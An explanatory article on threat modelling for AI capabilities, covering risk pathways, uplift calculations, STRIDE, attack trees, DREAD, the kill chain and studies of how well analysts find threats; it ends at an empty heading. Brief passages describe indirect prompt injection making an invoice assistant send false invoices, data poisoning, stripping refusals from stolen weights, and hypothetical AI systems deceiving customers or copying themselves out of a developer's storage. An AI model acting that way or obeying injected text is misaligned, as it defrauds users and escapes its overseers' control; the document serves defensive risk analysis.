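# Threat Modelling of AI Capabilities: From What a System Can Do to Scenarios of Harm That Can Be Tested

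## What it means to model threats from AI capabilities

Threat modelling of AI capabilities means working out how something an AI system can do might lead to serious harm, through which steps, and where someone could detect or stop them. AI developers, government institutes, regulators and academic researchers all do it. The name comes from computer security, where engineers map the ways an attacker might break into a system, using methods such as STRIDE and attack trees. Much of the rest of the practice comes from nuclear power and aerospace, industries that have long had to estimate the chance of accidents from few past cases. Threat modelling produces concrete scenarios that people can test, dispute and sometimes quantify.

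### From an email to a loss

A language model that writes fluent, personal emails is useful to many people, and a well-written email does no harm by itself. A fraudster could also use the model to trick people into sending money, which is called phishing, or spear-phishing when the message is tailored to one person. For this to succeed, the fraudster must want the money and have access to the model. The model must comply, or the fraudster must find a wording that gets around its refusals. The fraudster also needs addresses and a few facts about each recipient to make the message look personal. The email must get past the spam filter, and the recipient must believe it and act on it, for example by paying a false invoice. The bank must then let the payment through, and the money must be out of reach before anyone recalls it.

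Writing the email is a *capability*, something the system can do. Its knowledge of why people trust a message is *domain knowledge*, meaning knowledge of a field where such knowledge can enable harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) classifies AI-driven spear-phishing under knowledge of psychology and cognitive science. An *affordance* is something the system's setting lets it do. If a model can only return text to a chat window, the fraudster has to do the searching and sending. The same model with a web browser, a mail account and a thousand parallel copies could do most of the searching, writing and sending itself.

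A *propensity* is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way when it has the capability and opportunity to do so, such as a tendency to refuse requests that look like fraud. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can support compliance with EU rules, describes knowledge of a weapons field as a risk when the system also has a propensity to use its capabilities destructively. That condition fits a system acting on its own. When a person with a destructive aim directs the system, the system needs only a propensity to help.

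A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm, in this case a fraudster's ability to produce convincing personal messages in bulk. The *harm* is the resulting loss. A *risk pathway* is the chain of causes from the hazard to the harm. It ends in an *impact domain*, the part of life where people feel the harm (here, household or company finances). A *risk scenario* is one concrete instance of the pathway. For example, a fraudster with no programming skill uses a commercial chatbot to write to 400 small firms in the names of their real suppliers, and three of the firms each pay $8,000 into a false account.

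The *threat source* is whatever starts the chain. In this scenario it is a *threat actor*, a person or group whom analysts describe by aims, skills and resources. It could also be an accident, such as an assistant that handles a firm's email misreading a thread and sending customers the wrong account number. Or it could be the AI system itself, if it deceived customers to meet a sales target someone had set for it.

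Some writers use the word "threat" more narrowly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which there is usually an adversary who intends the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the term because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but it uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The wider use of "threat modelling" is still common in work on AI, and it is useful in practice because an analyst who starts by asking who the attacker is will tend to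 miss harms that have no attacker.

### A capability is a source of risk, not a risk

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that "model capabilities should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves." Touzet and colleagues made the same point in 2025. One reason is that risk, as safety engineers use the term, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A score of 80% on a test of email writing gives neither the probability that anyone will lose money nor the amount they would lose, so someone still has to calculate the risk, using the score as an input.

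For misuse, that calculation can be quite simple in outline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds it from four factors, which for the email case come to:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 fraudsters each send 10,000 messages a year, that one message in 10,000 leads to a payment, and that the average payment is $500. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. This is the *baseline*, meaning how likely and how large the harm is without the AI system. Suppose that with the system the fraudsters send three times as many messages, and the share that leads to a payment doubles. The expected loss rises to $300,000 a year. The *uplift* is the increase over the baseline, here $250,000, or a factor of six.

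Now suppose that banks begin to hold first payments to unfamiliar accounts, and that this stops nine in ten frauds. The expected loss with the model drops to $30,000, which is less than the original baseline, even though the model writes as well as before. The expected loss without the model drops to $5,000, so the model still multiplies the loss by six, but the uplift shrinks to $25,000. A claim that a model multiplies a risk by six therefore means little without the baseline.

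The published estimates also vary by scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the expected risk without AI to the risk when attackers have the best AI systems of the time, across a set of attack scenarios. AI raises the expected risk in nearly all of them, most of all in a phishing scenario, but lowers it in two others, one about espionage and one about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The figures rest on estimates by human experts and by language models standing in for experts, so the two decreases may be due as much to the estimation method as to a real reduction in risk. Still, the variation in results for the same generation of systems suggests that capability alone does not determine risk.

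One likely cause of the differences is the *bottleneck*, the missing step or resource that currently prevents a harm. Poor written English may be the bottleneck for one fraudster, and a fluent model removes it. A fraudster who already writes well but cannot move stolen money out of reach gains little from better prose.

Capability still matters. Chin, who follows the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, labels the capability itself as the hazard, partly because this matches what developers test. Developers can also measure capability before release, whereas they have little information about how many fraudsters there are or how vigilant banks are. And if a system cannot perform a step, it gives no direct help with that step. But it is hard to show that a system lacks an ability. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that tests establish only a lower bound, because testers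 who fail to draw out an ability have not proved its absence. Capability results are therefore better grounds for raising a concern than for dismissing one. Developers still tie their precautions largely to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will strengthen safeguards or stop. Jackson and colleagues warn that looking at capabilities in isolation can lead to overestimates of risk as well as underestimates.

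Analysts can also report quite different uplift for the same product because they choose different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a baseline of threat actors who make negligible or no use of AI. A developer about to release a new model might instead compare it with a world in which fraudsters already use competitors' models, and would probably find a smaller uplift. The first comparison measures what AI as a whole adds, while the second measures what one release adds. The first is also getting harder to make. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers come to use AI routinely in ways that outsiders cannot see. Trials with recruited participants, some with the model and some without, may then be the only way to measure uplift.

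### Threats to an AI system and threats from it

A security engineer who hears "AI threat modelling" will probably think first of attacks on the AI system. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) cites both as reasons why AI needs its own security rules. It expects developers and operators to do threat modelling in this sense, and to cover attacks that extract information about the training data from the model. The accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers engineers to two catalogues of such attacks,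 ATLAS from the American non-profit MITRE and the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, an open community for software security.

In a threat from an AI system, the system, or a person using it, harms somebody else. Studies of dangerous capabilities deal with these threats rather than with threats to the system itself. The draft Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the American standards agency, lists securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work, along with using AI for defence. NIST slides call the first "Securing AI in the enterprise" and the second "Protecting the enterprise from AI".

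NIST draws these areas as overlapping circles, and the email case shows why. If a company gives an assistant access to its mailbox, a message with a hidden instruction could make the assistant send a false invoice to every customer in the address book. The hidden instruction is an attack on an AI system, and the false invoices are harm that the system does to others.

Theft is another point of overlap. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can train away its refusals and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The European Commission chapter therefore lists vulnerability to theft and to the removal of guardrails among the sources of systemic risk, in the same appendix as capabilities and propensities. Its definition of insider threats even includes AI models, such as one that copies itself out of the developer's storage and is thus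 both the attacker and the asset to protect.

### The societal threat landscape

Wisakanto and colleagues use the term *societal threat landscape* for every pathway, direct or indirect, by which AI systems could harm society or the living world that supports it. The firm that pays a false invoice is harmed directly. The same emails might also do indirect harm if they lead people to stop trusting real messages from their bank or doctor. Nobody could list every pathway, so the analyst has to choose between covering many roughly and a few well. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, guided by a taxonomy of system aspects, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" serves governance better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

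Most other work covers fewer risks. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some forms of loss of human control over AI. The European Commission chapter requires developers always to consider those three areas and harmful manipulation, and to look for further risks themselves. Chin adds environmental and geopolitical risk, and notes that the literature often neglects second-order effects, such as political instability caused by mass unemployment. If little has been written about a pathway to harm, the reason may be that few researchers have studied it, so the gap is weak evidence that the pathway is safe.

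### The sequence of work

Terminology differs from one group to the next, but the work itself tends to follow much the same order.

1. Identify hazards. Analysts go through what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and ask what harm could follow from each.
2. Build pathways. They connect each hazard to a harm step by step, working forwards from the system and backwards from the loss.
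3. Make scenarios testable. "The model helps fraudsters" is too vague to check. "People who use the model get more recipients to click a link, in a trial with consent, than people who do not" is something an experimenter can find to be false.
4. Gather evidence on each step, the bottlenecks above all.
5. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and state how uncertain the estimate is.
6. Decide whether to release the system, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back.

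The European Commission chapter sets out similar steps for developers, from identifying risks and writing scenarios to deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It allows the stages of analysis to overlap and repeat, and it adds monitoring after release. In practice, analysts return to an earlier step when an incident or test result surprises them.

Threat modelling deliberately puts scenarios before measurement. Jackson and colleagues complain that in current practice one group writes scenarios while another collects numbers, so what gets measured depends on what data is available. In the email case, this could produce an excellent benchmark of prose style but no information on how often banks stop fraudulent payments, which may matter more to the loss. They also hold that building the model is worthwhile before anyone assigns probabilities, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and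 gaps in the evidence.

### Kinds of evidence

Jackson and colleagues sort the data for risk models into experimental, historical and expert. A threat model also draws on structured analysis and on the documents that developers and regulators publish. Each kind answers a different question:

- Structured analysis: which harms could follow from this system, and by which steps?
- Published frameworks and rules: which capabilities do developers and regulators treat as dangerous, and what have developers undertaken to do about them?
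- Experiments: can the system perform a given step under test conditions, and do people perform it better with the system than without?
- Observation of misuse and incidents: has this happened outside the laboratory, and with what result?
- Expert judgement: how likely is a step that nobody has been able to measure?

These kinds of evidence depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed probabilities when they have no test results or incidents to calibrate against. Incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI, and a benchmark can indicate that a capability exists but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Jackson and colleagues say it is still an open problem how best to select and combine such different evidence.

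## Threat modelling in security engineering

Security engineers look for threats while a product is still a design, because changes are cheap then. A flaw that somebody spots on a whiteboard may cost an afternoon, while in a finished product the same flaw can force several teams to rewrite code that other software already depends on. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, likens the practice to the builder's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. Shostack, who led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions:

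1. *What are we working on?* The team sketches the system, or only the part it is changing this month. Shostack avoids the word "building" here, because it invites people to reopen decisions about parts that are already finished.
2. *What can go wrong?* Any answer counts. Engineers who start by asking what a "threat" is can end up arguing about the word.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* The team can reduce a risk, remove it, pass it to someone else or accept it. A firm that never uses the pictures of identity cards it collects at sign-up can stop collecting them.
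4. *Did we do a good job?* This began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack now also asks whether the work was worth the time, and whether later incidents and paid test attacks turn up fewer surprises.

Most of the field's named methods help with one of these questions. Data-flow diagrams describe the system. STRIDE, attack trees, misuse cases, the kill chain and ATT&CK help people think of what can go wrong, and DREAD scores help them decide what to deal with first.

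### Drawing the system

A *data-flow diagram* shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. Engineers drew such diagrams in the 1970s, before anyone used them for security. In these diagrams, *external entities* are the people and outside systems that send or receive data, *processes* are running programs, *data stores* are files and databases, and *data flows* are the arrows between them.

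Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to handle its invoices. Suppliers email invoices to the firm's mail server, which files them in a mailbox. The assistant reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank details in a locked file, and prepares a payment for the bookkeeper to approve. A data flow diagram of this system has two external entities (the supplier and the bookkeeper), two processes (the mail server and the assistant), two data stores (the mailbox and the supplier file) and five data flows.

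The team then draws *trust boundaries*, lines that separate parts of the system with different levels of trust. One boundary runs between the supplier and the mail server, since anybody on the internet can send the firm an email. Another runs between the mailbox and the assistant. The mailbox belongs to the firm, but strangers wrote much of the text in it, which leaves the assistant open to indirect prompt injection. A team that treats everything inside its own network as trusted would miss this boundary.

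The team also writes down its assumptions, for example that the connection to the mail server is encrypted. Some threats apply only if an assumption holds, and others only if it fails. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for software developers, warns that engineers cannot prove a system secure by securing each component, because threats often appear only when systems are joined into a larger one. In most of those cases, joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The firm's mailbox, for example, was harmless storage until someone connected it to a program that acts on the emails it reads.

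### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, two Microsoft engineers, proposed STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, an article published in an internal company journal on 1 April 1999. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, nobody outside Microsoft could read it for more than a decade. The article defines a *threat* as "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise" that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and an *attack* is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. This definition of a threat includes accidents, so it comes close to what safety engineers call a hazard.

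The six letters stand for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example from Kohnfelder and Garg | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects passwords | A fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters data on its way across a network | Someone changes an account number in the supplier file |
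| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | A user deletes sensitive files on a system that keeps no record of it | The bookkeeper denies approving a payment, and no log can settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic | The assistant mentions one supplier's prices in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Availability | Malicious network packets crash a server | Thousands of junk invoices keep the assistant busy on payday |
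| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user exploits a programming error to gain an administrator's rights | A hidden instruction gets the assistant to use its file access on a stranger's behalf |

An engineer can use the six words as a prompt for brainstorming. The more thorough version, STRIDE per element, pairs each element of the diagram with the threats that apply to its type. External entities can be spoofed or deny what they did. Data flows and data stores face tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Processes face all six threats. The invoice system has two external entities with two threats each, two processes with six each, and seven flows and stores with three each, which makes 4 + 12 + 21 = 37 pairs to examine. For each pair, the analyst checks a list of more concrete threats and drops those the assumptions rule out.

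*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes STRIDE per element as a practical approach that non-experts can use. Developers, testers and managers at the company learned to derive threats from a diagram using Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007). Because the approach is thorough, it produces a long list of threats. Analysts usually shorten the list by *reduction*, which means examining one of several similar elements and applying the result to the rest.

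### Attack trees

An analyst using STRIDE starts from the parts of a system, whereas one building an *attack tree* starts from what an attacker wants and works back to the ways of getting it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and breaks it down into subgoals until each branch ends in a leaf, a step that somebody can price or judge. The attacker needs only one of the branches at an OR node but all of them at an AND node.

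An attacker can read the locked supplier file by logging in as an employee or by bribing an administrator. To log in, the attacker has to both steal a password and defeat the second factor, such as a code sent to the employee's phone.

- Read the supplier file (OR)
  - Log in as an employee (AND)
    - Steal a password: $1,000
    - Defeat the second factor: $4,000
  - Bribe an administrator: $20,000

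The cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches, since the attacker has to pay for every step. The cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch, on the assumption that the attacker will choose it. So the cheapest attack on the file costs

min(1,000 + 4,000, 20,000) = $5,000.

The tree becomes more useful when the analyst changes a leaf and recalculates:

| Change | Logging in | Bribery | Cheapest attack |
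|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| The bribe falls to $6,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| The bribe falls to $4,500 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Stealing a password becomes ten times cheaper | $4,100 | $20,000 | $4,100 |
| Defeating the second factor becomes ten times cheaper | $1,400 | $20,000 | $1,400 |
| Defeating the second factor becomes ten times dearer | $41,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

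A cheaper bribe makes no difference until it costs less than $5,000. If a language model made password theft ten times cheaper, say by writing the phishing emails, the whole attack would cost only 18% less, because most of the cost is in defeating the second factor. A tool that made that step ten times cheaper would cut the total by 72%. Someone who measured only how well each tool performed its own step would find the same tenfold improvement in both cases.

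In the last row, the defender makes the second factor ten times harder to defeat, but the cost of the attack only quadruples, because the attacker turns to bribery instead. Schneier gives a similar example of a physical safe. The cheapest attack without special equipment is to pay a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten people.

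Defenders often worry about the wrong branch of an attack tree. Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users argued about how long their encryption keys should be, but an attacker could read a victim's mail more easily by recording their keystrokes or tampering with the program on their hard drive than by breaking the encryption.

The prices assigned to an attack tree's leaves depend on who is attacking. Schneier points out that terrorists may accept dying for their goal, whereas bored graduate students will probably not resort to blackmail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book excerpt on attack trees, notes that leaf prices are often based on the assumption that the attacker has to hire help, but an attacker who already has the skills may mainly need time. An AI system that supplies a missing skill could similarly change the prices for many attackers at once.

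Analysts can also assign probabilities to the leaves. If password theft works half the time and defeating the second factor works one time in ten, the login route works one time in twenty, provided the two are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who is good at stealing passwords is likely to be better than average at the next step too, so the true figure may be higher. Unlike pumps and valves, attackers also look at the defences and pick their route accordingly. This is one reason to be careful about borrowing the arithmetic of fault trees, the similar diagrams nuclear engineers use for equipment failures.

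An attack tree is less reliable when its list of branches is incomplete. A route the analyst forgot might be cheaper than all the others, and including it could never make the cheapest attack more expensive, so a tree with missing routes tends to make a system look safer than it is. (Forgetting a necessary step on a known route has the opposite effect.) Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, several times over a few months if necessary, and concedes that people may still forget an attack.

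### Misuse cases and DREAD scores

Software designers describe what a system should do in *use cases*, short step-by-step accounts of a user reaching a goal. A *misuse case* describes in the same way how someone could cause harm. Two Norwegian researchers, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, developed the idea and a template for it. For the invoice system, a misuse case might be called "Redirect a supplier's payments". The misuser, an outsider with an email account but no access to the firm's network, finds out who supplies the firm, emails the firm in the supplier's name to announce a new bank account, and waits for the assistant to update the supplier file. The template also has space to list points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse. Here, the bookkeeper could ring the supplier on a known number before anyone changes an account.

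Misuse cases are easy to read, and managers and lawyers can challenge them without learning a notation. But on their own they come with no checklist of threats, so they cover only the threats their writers think of.

A team that has found dozens of threats must decide which to deal with first. With DREAD, a scoring scheme also from Microsoft, the team scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker would find the weakness). The team then adds up the scores.

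Adding the scores can rank a minor flaw above a serious one. Suppose an obscure trick makes the assistant send out the whole supplier file. The team might score it 10 for damage, 10 for reproducibility, 5 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 1 for discoverability, a total of 36. A second flaw lets anyone garble the logo on the firm's payment notices. It scores 1 for damage and 10 in every other category, a total of 41, so it ranks above the leak, even though an attack that does almost no damage should rank low however easy it is.

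Critics also objected that the scores were subjective, since nothing defines the difference between a 6 and a 7, and two competent engineers can rank the same threats differently. Including discoverability lowers the risk score of flaws that are merely hidden, although attackers specialise in finding them. Microsoft had dropped DREAD by 2008. The problem of subjective scores applies to AI too, where it is just as tempting to add up ratings for capability, access and severity and treat the total as a measure of risk.

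### The kill chain and ATT&CK

In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin described the *intrusion kill chain*, seven phases through which an outside attacker breaks into a network and does what they came to do. An attack on the invoice firm might run as follows:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out who the firm's suppliers are.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides malicious code in a document that looks like an invoice.
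3. Delivery: the attacker emails it to the bookkeeper.
4. Exploitation: the bookkeeper opens it, and the code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back into the computer.
6. Command and control: the computer contacts the attacker's server for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies the supplier file.

The attacker has to complete every phase of the chain, so the defender needs to stop only one. This is more hopeful than the usual saying that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once, but it applies only to attacks that follow the chain. An intruder with a stolen password may need no malicious code, and a dishonest employee already has access.

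MITRE's ATT&CK is a much more detailed catalogue of what intruders do. Its *tactics* are an intruder's immediate aims, such as getting in or taking data out, and its *techniques* are the ways of achieving them. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in, and ATT&CK lists variants that use an attachment or a link. Unlike the stages of the kill chain, tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder may return to the same one many times.

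The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* explains how to use the catalogue within Shostack's four questions. In its worked example, a hypothetical security team identifies the critical components of a device that depends on a mobile app and cloud services, ranks the threats to them and recommends countermeasures. The guide's main claim is that data on real attackers considerably improves the answer to what can go wrong. This is plausible for the example device, which is modelled on a popular commercial product. But MITRE compiles ATT&CK from observed attacks, so it omits methods that have not yet been used or have gone unnoticed. This gap matters most when a new technology is changing what attackers can do.

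### How well people do it

Microsoft and others used STRIDE for years before outsiders measured how well it worked. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked 57 final-year computer science master's students to apply it to a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had seven and a half hours of lectures, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft had received no more than two hours of training. They then had a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish at home. Two of the researchers independently judged each reported threat and disagreed on fewer than 4%.

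The teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats an hour. Writing the threats up as misuse cases halved that rate. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. They missed denial-of-service threats most often and made the most mistakes about repudiation, where many of their threats were too vague to check.

Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, so time does not seem to explain the differences. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and in their final exams they still seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to find more of them, which suggests that a team's confidence is a poor guide to how complete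 its work is.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, up from 14. The teams found 0.5 threats an hour. Of the threats they reported, 76% were correct, and they found 31% of all the threats that applied. With only four teams, the drop in speed could be due to chance, but the teams again missed a large share of the threats.

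These were students working on a single system, and professionals may do better. But the test was generous in one respect, because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it applied to the system and was in the method's published catalogue, which the students had in front of them. The 36% is therefore the share of known threats that the students found, and it leaves out any threat that nobody had listed.

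The study also found some benefit. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams wrote almost nothing about how the system should verify its users, although their instructors had explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they called for stronger passwords, expiring sessions and ways for the system to prove its identity to customers. Teams would probably improve somewhat on any second attempt at the same system, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to STRIDE.

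Working through a diagram element by element may also leave too little attention for the most serious threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. One group considered risk from the start, and the other ranked threats by risk only at the end. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether the attacks were feasible. The other group found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. The two groups did not differ in how quickly they found high-priority threats, so the risk-first group may have found more of them partly because it worked longer.

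The best-known field study took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) introduced 25 of its staff to threat modelling. The group included security engineers, analysts, support staff and IT leaders, according to the trade publication TechBeacon. The study used centre-of-gravity analysis, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE. Participants ask what an organisation most depends on to do its work and how an adversary could take it away. Stevens and colleagues surveyed the participants, trained them for an hour, surveyed them again and met with each of them to build a threat model. They followed up after 30 days and examined the results after 120.

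After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants were still using the method regularly without any prompting. Over 120 days, the defences that participants had designed blocked 541 distinct intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and staff fixed three weaknesses in public-facing servers. These results look excellent for an hour's training, but there was again no comparison group, and experienced staff might have added some of these defences anyway once they had set aside the time to think. The participants also knew their own systems, unlike the students, and spent an average of 37 minutes on each threat. The study is good evidence that threat modelling can prompt useful work in a real organisation, but it does not give a rate of missed threats, because nobody had a full list of the threats to New York City to check against.

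### What carries over to harm in society

Much of this is useful for analysing how AI could harm people outside the system. An analyst can state assumptions, describe attackers by their skills and resources, and look for a step where the chain would be easy to break. Attack trees are especially useful here because their arithmetic also works for steps that don't take place on a computer. In Schneier's example, attackers trying to open a safe bribe and threaten people. A tree for invoice fraud could include deceiving a bookkeeper and moving the money abroad, and the analyst could ask which of these steps a better language model makes easier.

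STRIDE carries over less well, because it covers ways a system can fail its owner, while people who misuse an AI system may need only legitimate access. Suppose the fraudster who writes false invoices has a paid account with a chatbot company. The account is genuine, nobody has tampered with the model, no secrets leak and the service runs perfectly. An engineer could work through all six categories for the chatbot and find nothing wrong, even though it is helping to defraud small firms. Kohnfelder and Garg did discuss some harms from people and programs with legitimate access, such as a rogue administrator or trusted software that sends a user's details to its maker, but they put these among the threats that software alone cannot fully address.

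A data-flow diagram also needs an outer boundary, and a general-purpose model doesn't have an obvious one. The same model may run in thousands of products, and the path to a loss may go through an email provider, a bank and a bookkeeper, none of whom appear on the developer's diagram. Shostack advises each team to concentrate on what it is working on. He acknowledges the concern that some threats appear only when the system is viewed as a whole, but warns that as the view widens, people can act on a smaller share of the analysis. This is good advice for a product team, but someone analysing harm to society cannot follow it, because the harm lies mostly in the parts it leaves out.

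Also, no single party owns what is at risk. A company that models threats to its own customer database can usually pay for the defence, and it bears much of the loss if the defence fails. In the fraud case, the developer controls the model, the bank controls the payment and the victim loses the money. The question "What are we going to do about it?" is hard to answer when no single group controls the defences and bears the loss. If the developer decides to accept the risk, it is mostly accepting it on behalf of other people. Those who might object are often outsiders, such as academics or consumer groups. Shostack notes in a paper on power and threat modelling that people who did not build a system differ from those who did in their access to information, their skills and their choices.

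A general-purpose model also has no complete list of functions. The students who analysed the publishing system had about 50 pages of documentation and 30 use cases, but no equivalent exists for a large language model, whose users keep finding new things to do with it. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this is not possible for the most advanced AI systems. They add that STRIDE, ATT&CK and PASTA, a seven-stage method centred on business risk, were made for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. These methods do not account for an AI system that attacks on its own, or for capabilities that improve so fast that a weakness nobody could exploit last year becomes easy to exploit. They also provide no way to trace how a particular capability makes a particular attack possible.

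An attack tree can meet part of this criticism, since an analyst can update the cost estimates on its leaves whenever a new model comes out, but the tree will still lack any branch that nobody thought of. People who had a published catalogue to consult still missed nearly two thirds of the threats in it. No agreed catalogue exists of the harms that AI systems could do to society, so analysts cannot work out what share they are missing. They can, however, list what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and go through that list as a security engineer goes through the elements of a diagram.

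## Finding hazards by going through capabilities, knowledge and affordances

An analyst can identify many hazards from a description of the system before anyone runs a test. This takes little effort and can start while the system is still a plan, but it produces weaker evidence than an experiment. For example, reasoning that an assistant with access to a mailbox could send false invoices shows that the harm is conceivable, but not that anyone could get this particular assistant to do it. The list of hazards still matters because it largely determines what people test later, so a hazard that nobody listed will probably go untested.

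Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and that the methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for the most advanced models. What such a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools it can use and how it interacts with the products built around it.

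### Four categories and five levels

Engineers who assess a power grid can divide it into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this works poorly for a modern AI system, because nobody can easily break a neural network down into parts with known functions. They divide up the system's characteristics instead, and call these *aspects*. Their method, *aspect-oriented hazard analysis*, sorts the aspects into four categories:

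| Category | Aspect groups | Some of the aspects | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning; Agency; General Knowledge Structure; Environment Interaction; Richness of Engagement | Deductive Reasoning, Situational Awareness, Programmatic Tool Use, Multilinguality | The assistant reads an invoice and works out what the firm owes |
| Domain knowledge | High-risk Knowledge Domain | Software & AI Engineering, Life & Environmental Sciences, Social Sciences | It knows how suppliers usually announce new bank details |
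| Affordances | Operational Affordance | Tool Accessibility, Access Control, Speed & Scale | It can open the supplier file and prepare payments |
| Impact domains | Individual; Societal; Biosphere | Economic & Opportunities, Collective Psychology & Epistemics, Biodiversity & Ecosystem Structure | The owner loses money, and a supplier goes unpaid |

Including impact domains lets an assessor start from what could be harmed as well as from the technology. Someone who starts from biodiversity, for example, will ask questions that would rarely come up in a review of a chatbot's features.

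Below the categories and groups come the aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally single hazards, which makes five levels in all. AI-driven spear-phishing, for example, is a single hazard with this place in the taxonomy:

Domain Knowledge → High-risk Knowledge Domain → Social Sciences → Psychology and Cognitive Science → AI-driven spear-phishing

(Wisakanto and colleagues do not name the aspect in this example, but Social Sciences is the closest fit.) Under Societal Infrastructure & Institutions, one of the single hazards is a critical power grid failure caused by AI. Under Ecosystem Processes & Life Cycles, a microbe that someone has used AI to optimise for farming spreads out of control and disrupts the nutrient cycle.

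The top three levels contain ten groups and about 60 aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues derived them by asking what any intelligent system needs in order to perceive its surroundings, process information and act. They left the details to a companion paper that had not yet appeared, so it is hard to check why they chose these aspects.

The bottom two levels contain only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit the system in front of them. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest four places to look:

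- established catalogues from other fields, such as ATT&CK
- studies of AI hazards in one domain, such as finance or biosecurity
- collections of AI risks and incidents
- new ideas from experts, other stakeholders and language models, with a person checking what the models suggest

Some aspects overlap on purpose. For example, an email with a hidden instruction that gets the assistant to prepare a false payment could go under Programmatic Tool Use, a capability, or Tool Accessibility, an affordance. The overlap gives an assessor two chances to notice the same hazard. But because a hazard can be listed twice, the number of hazards would be a misleading measure of danger.

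### Raising one aspect at a time

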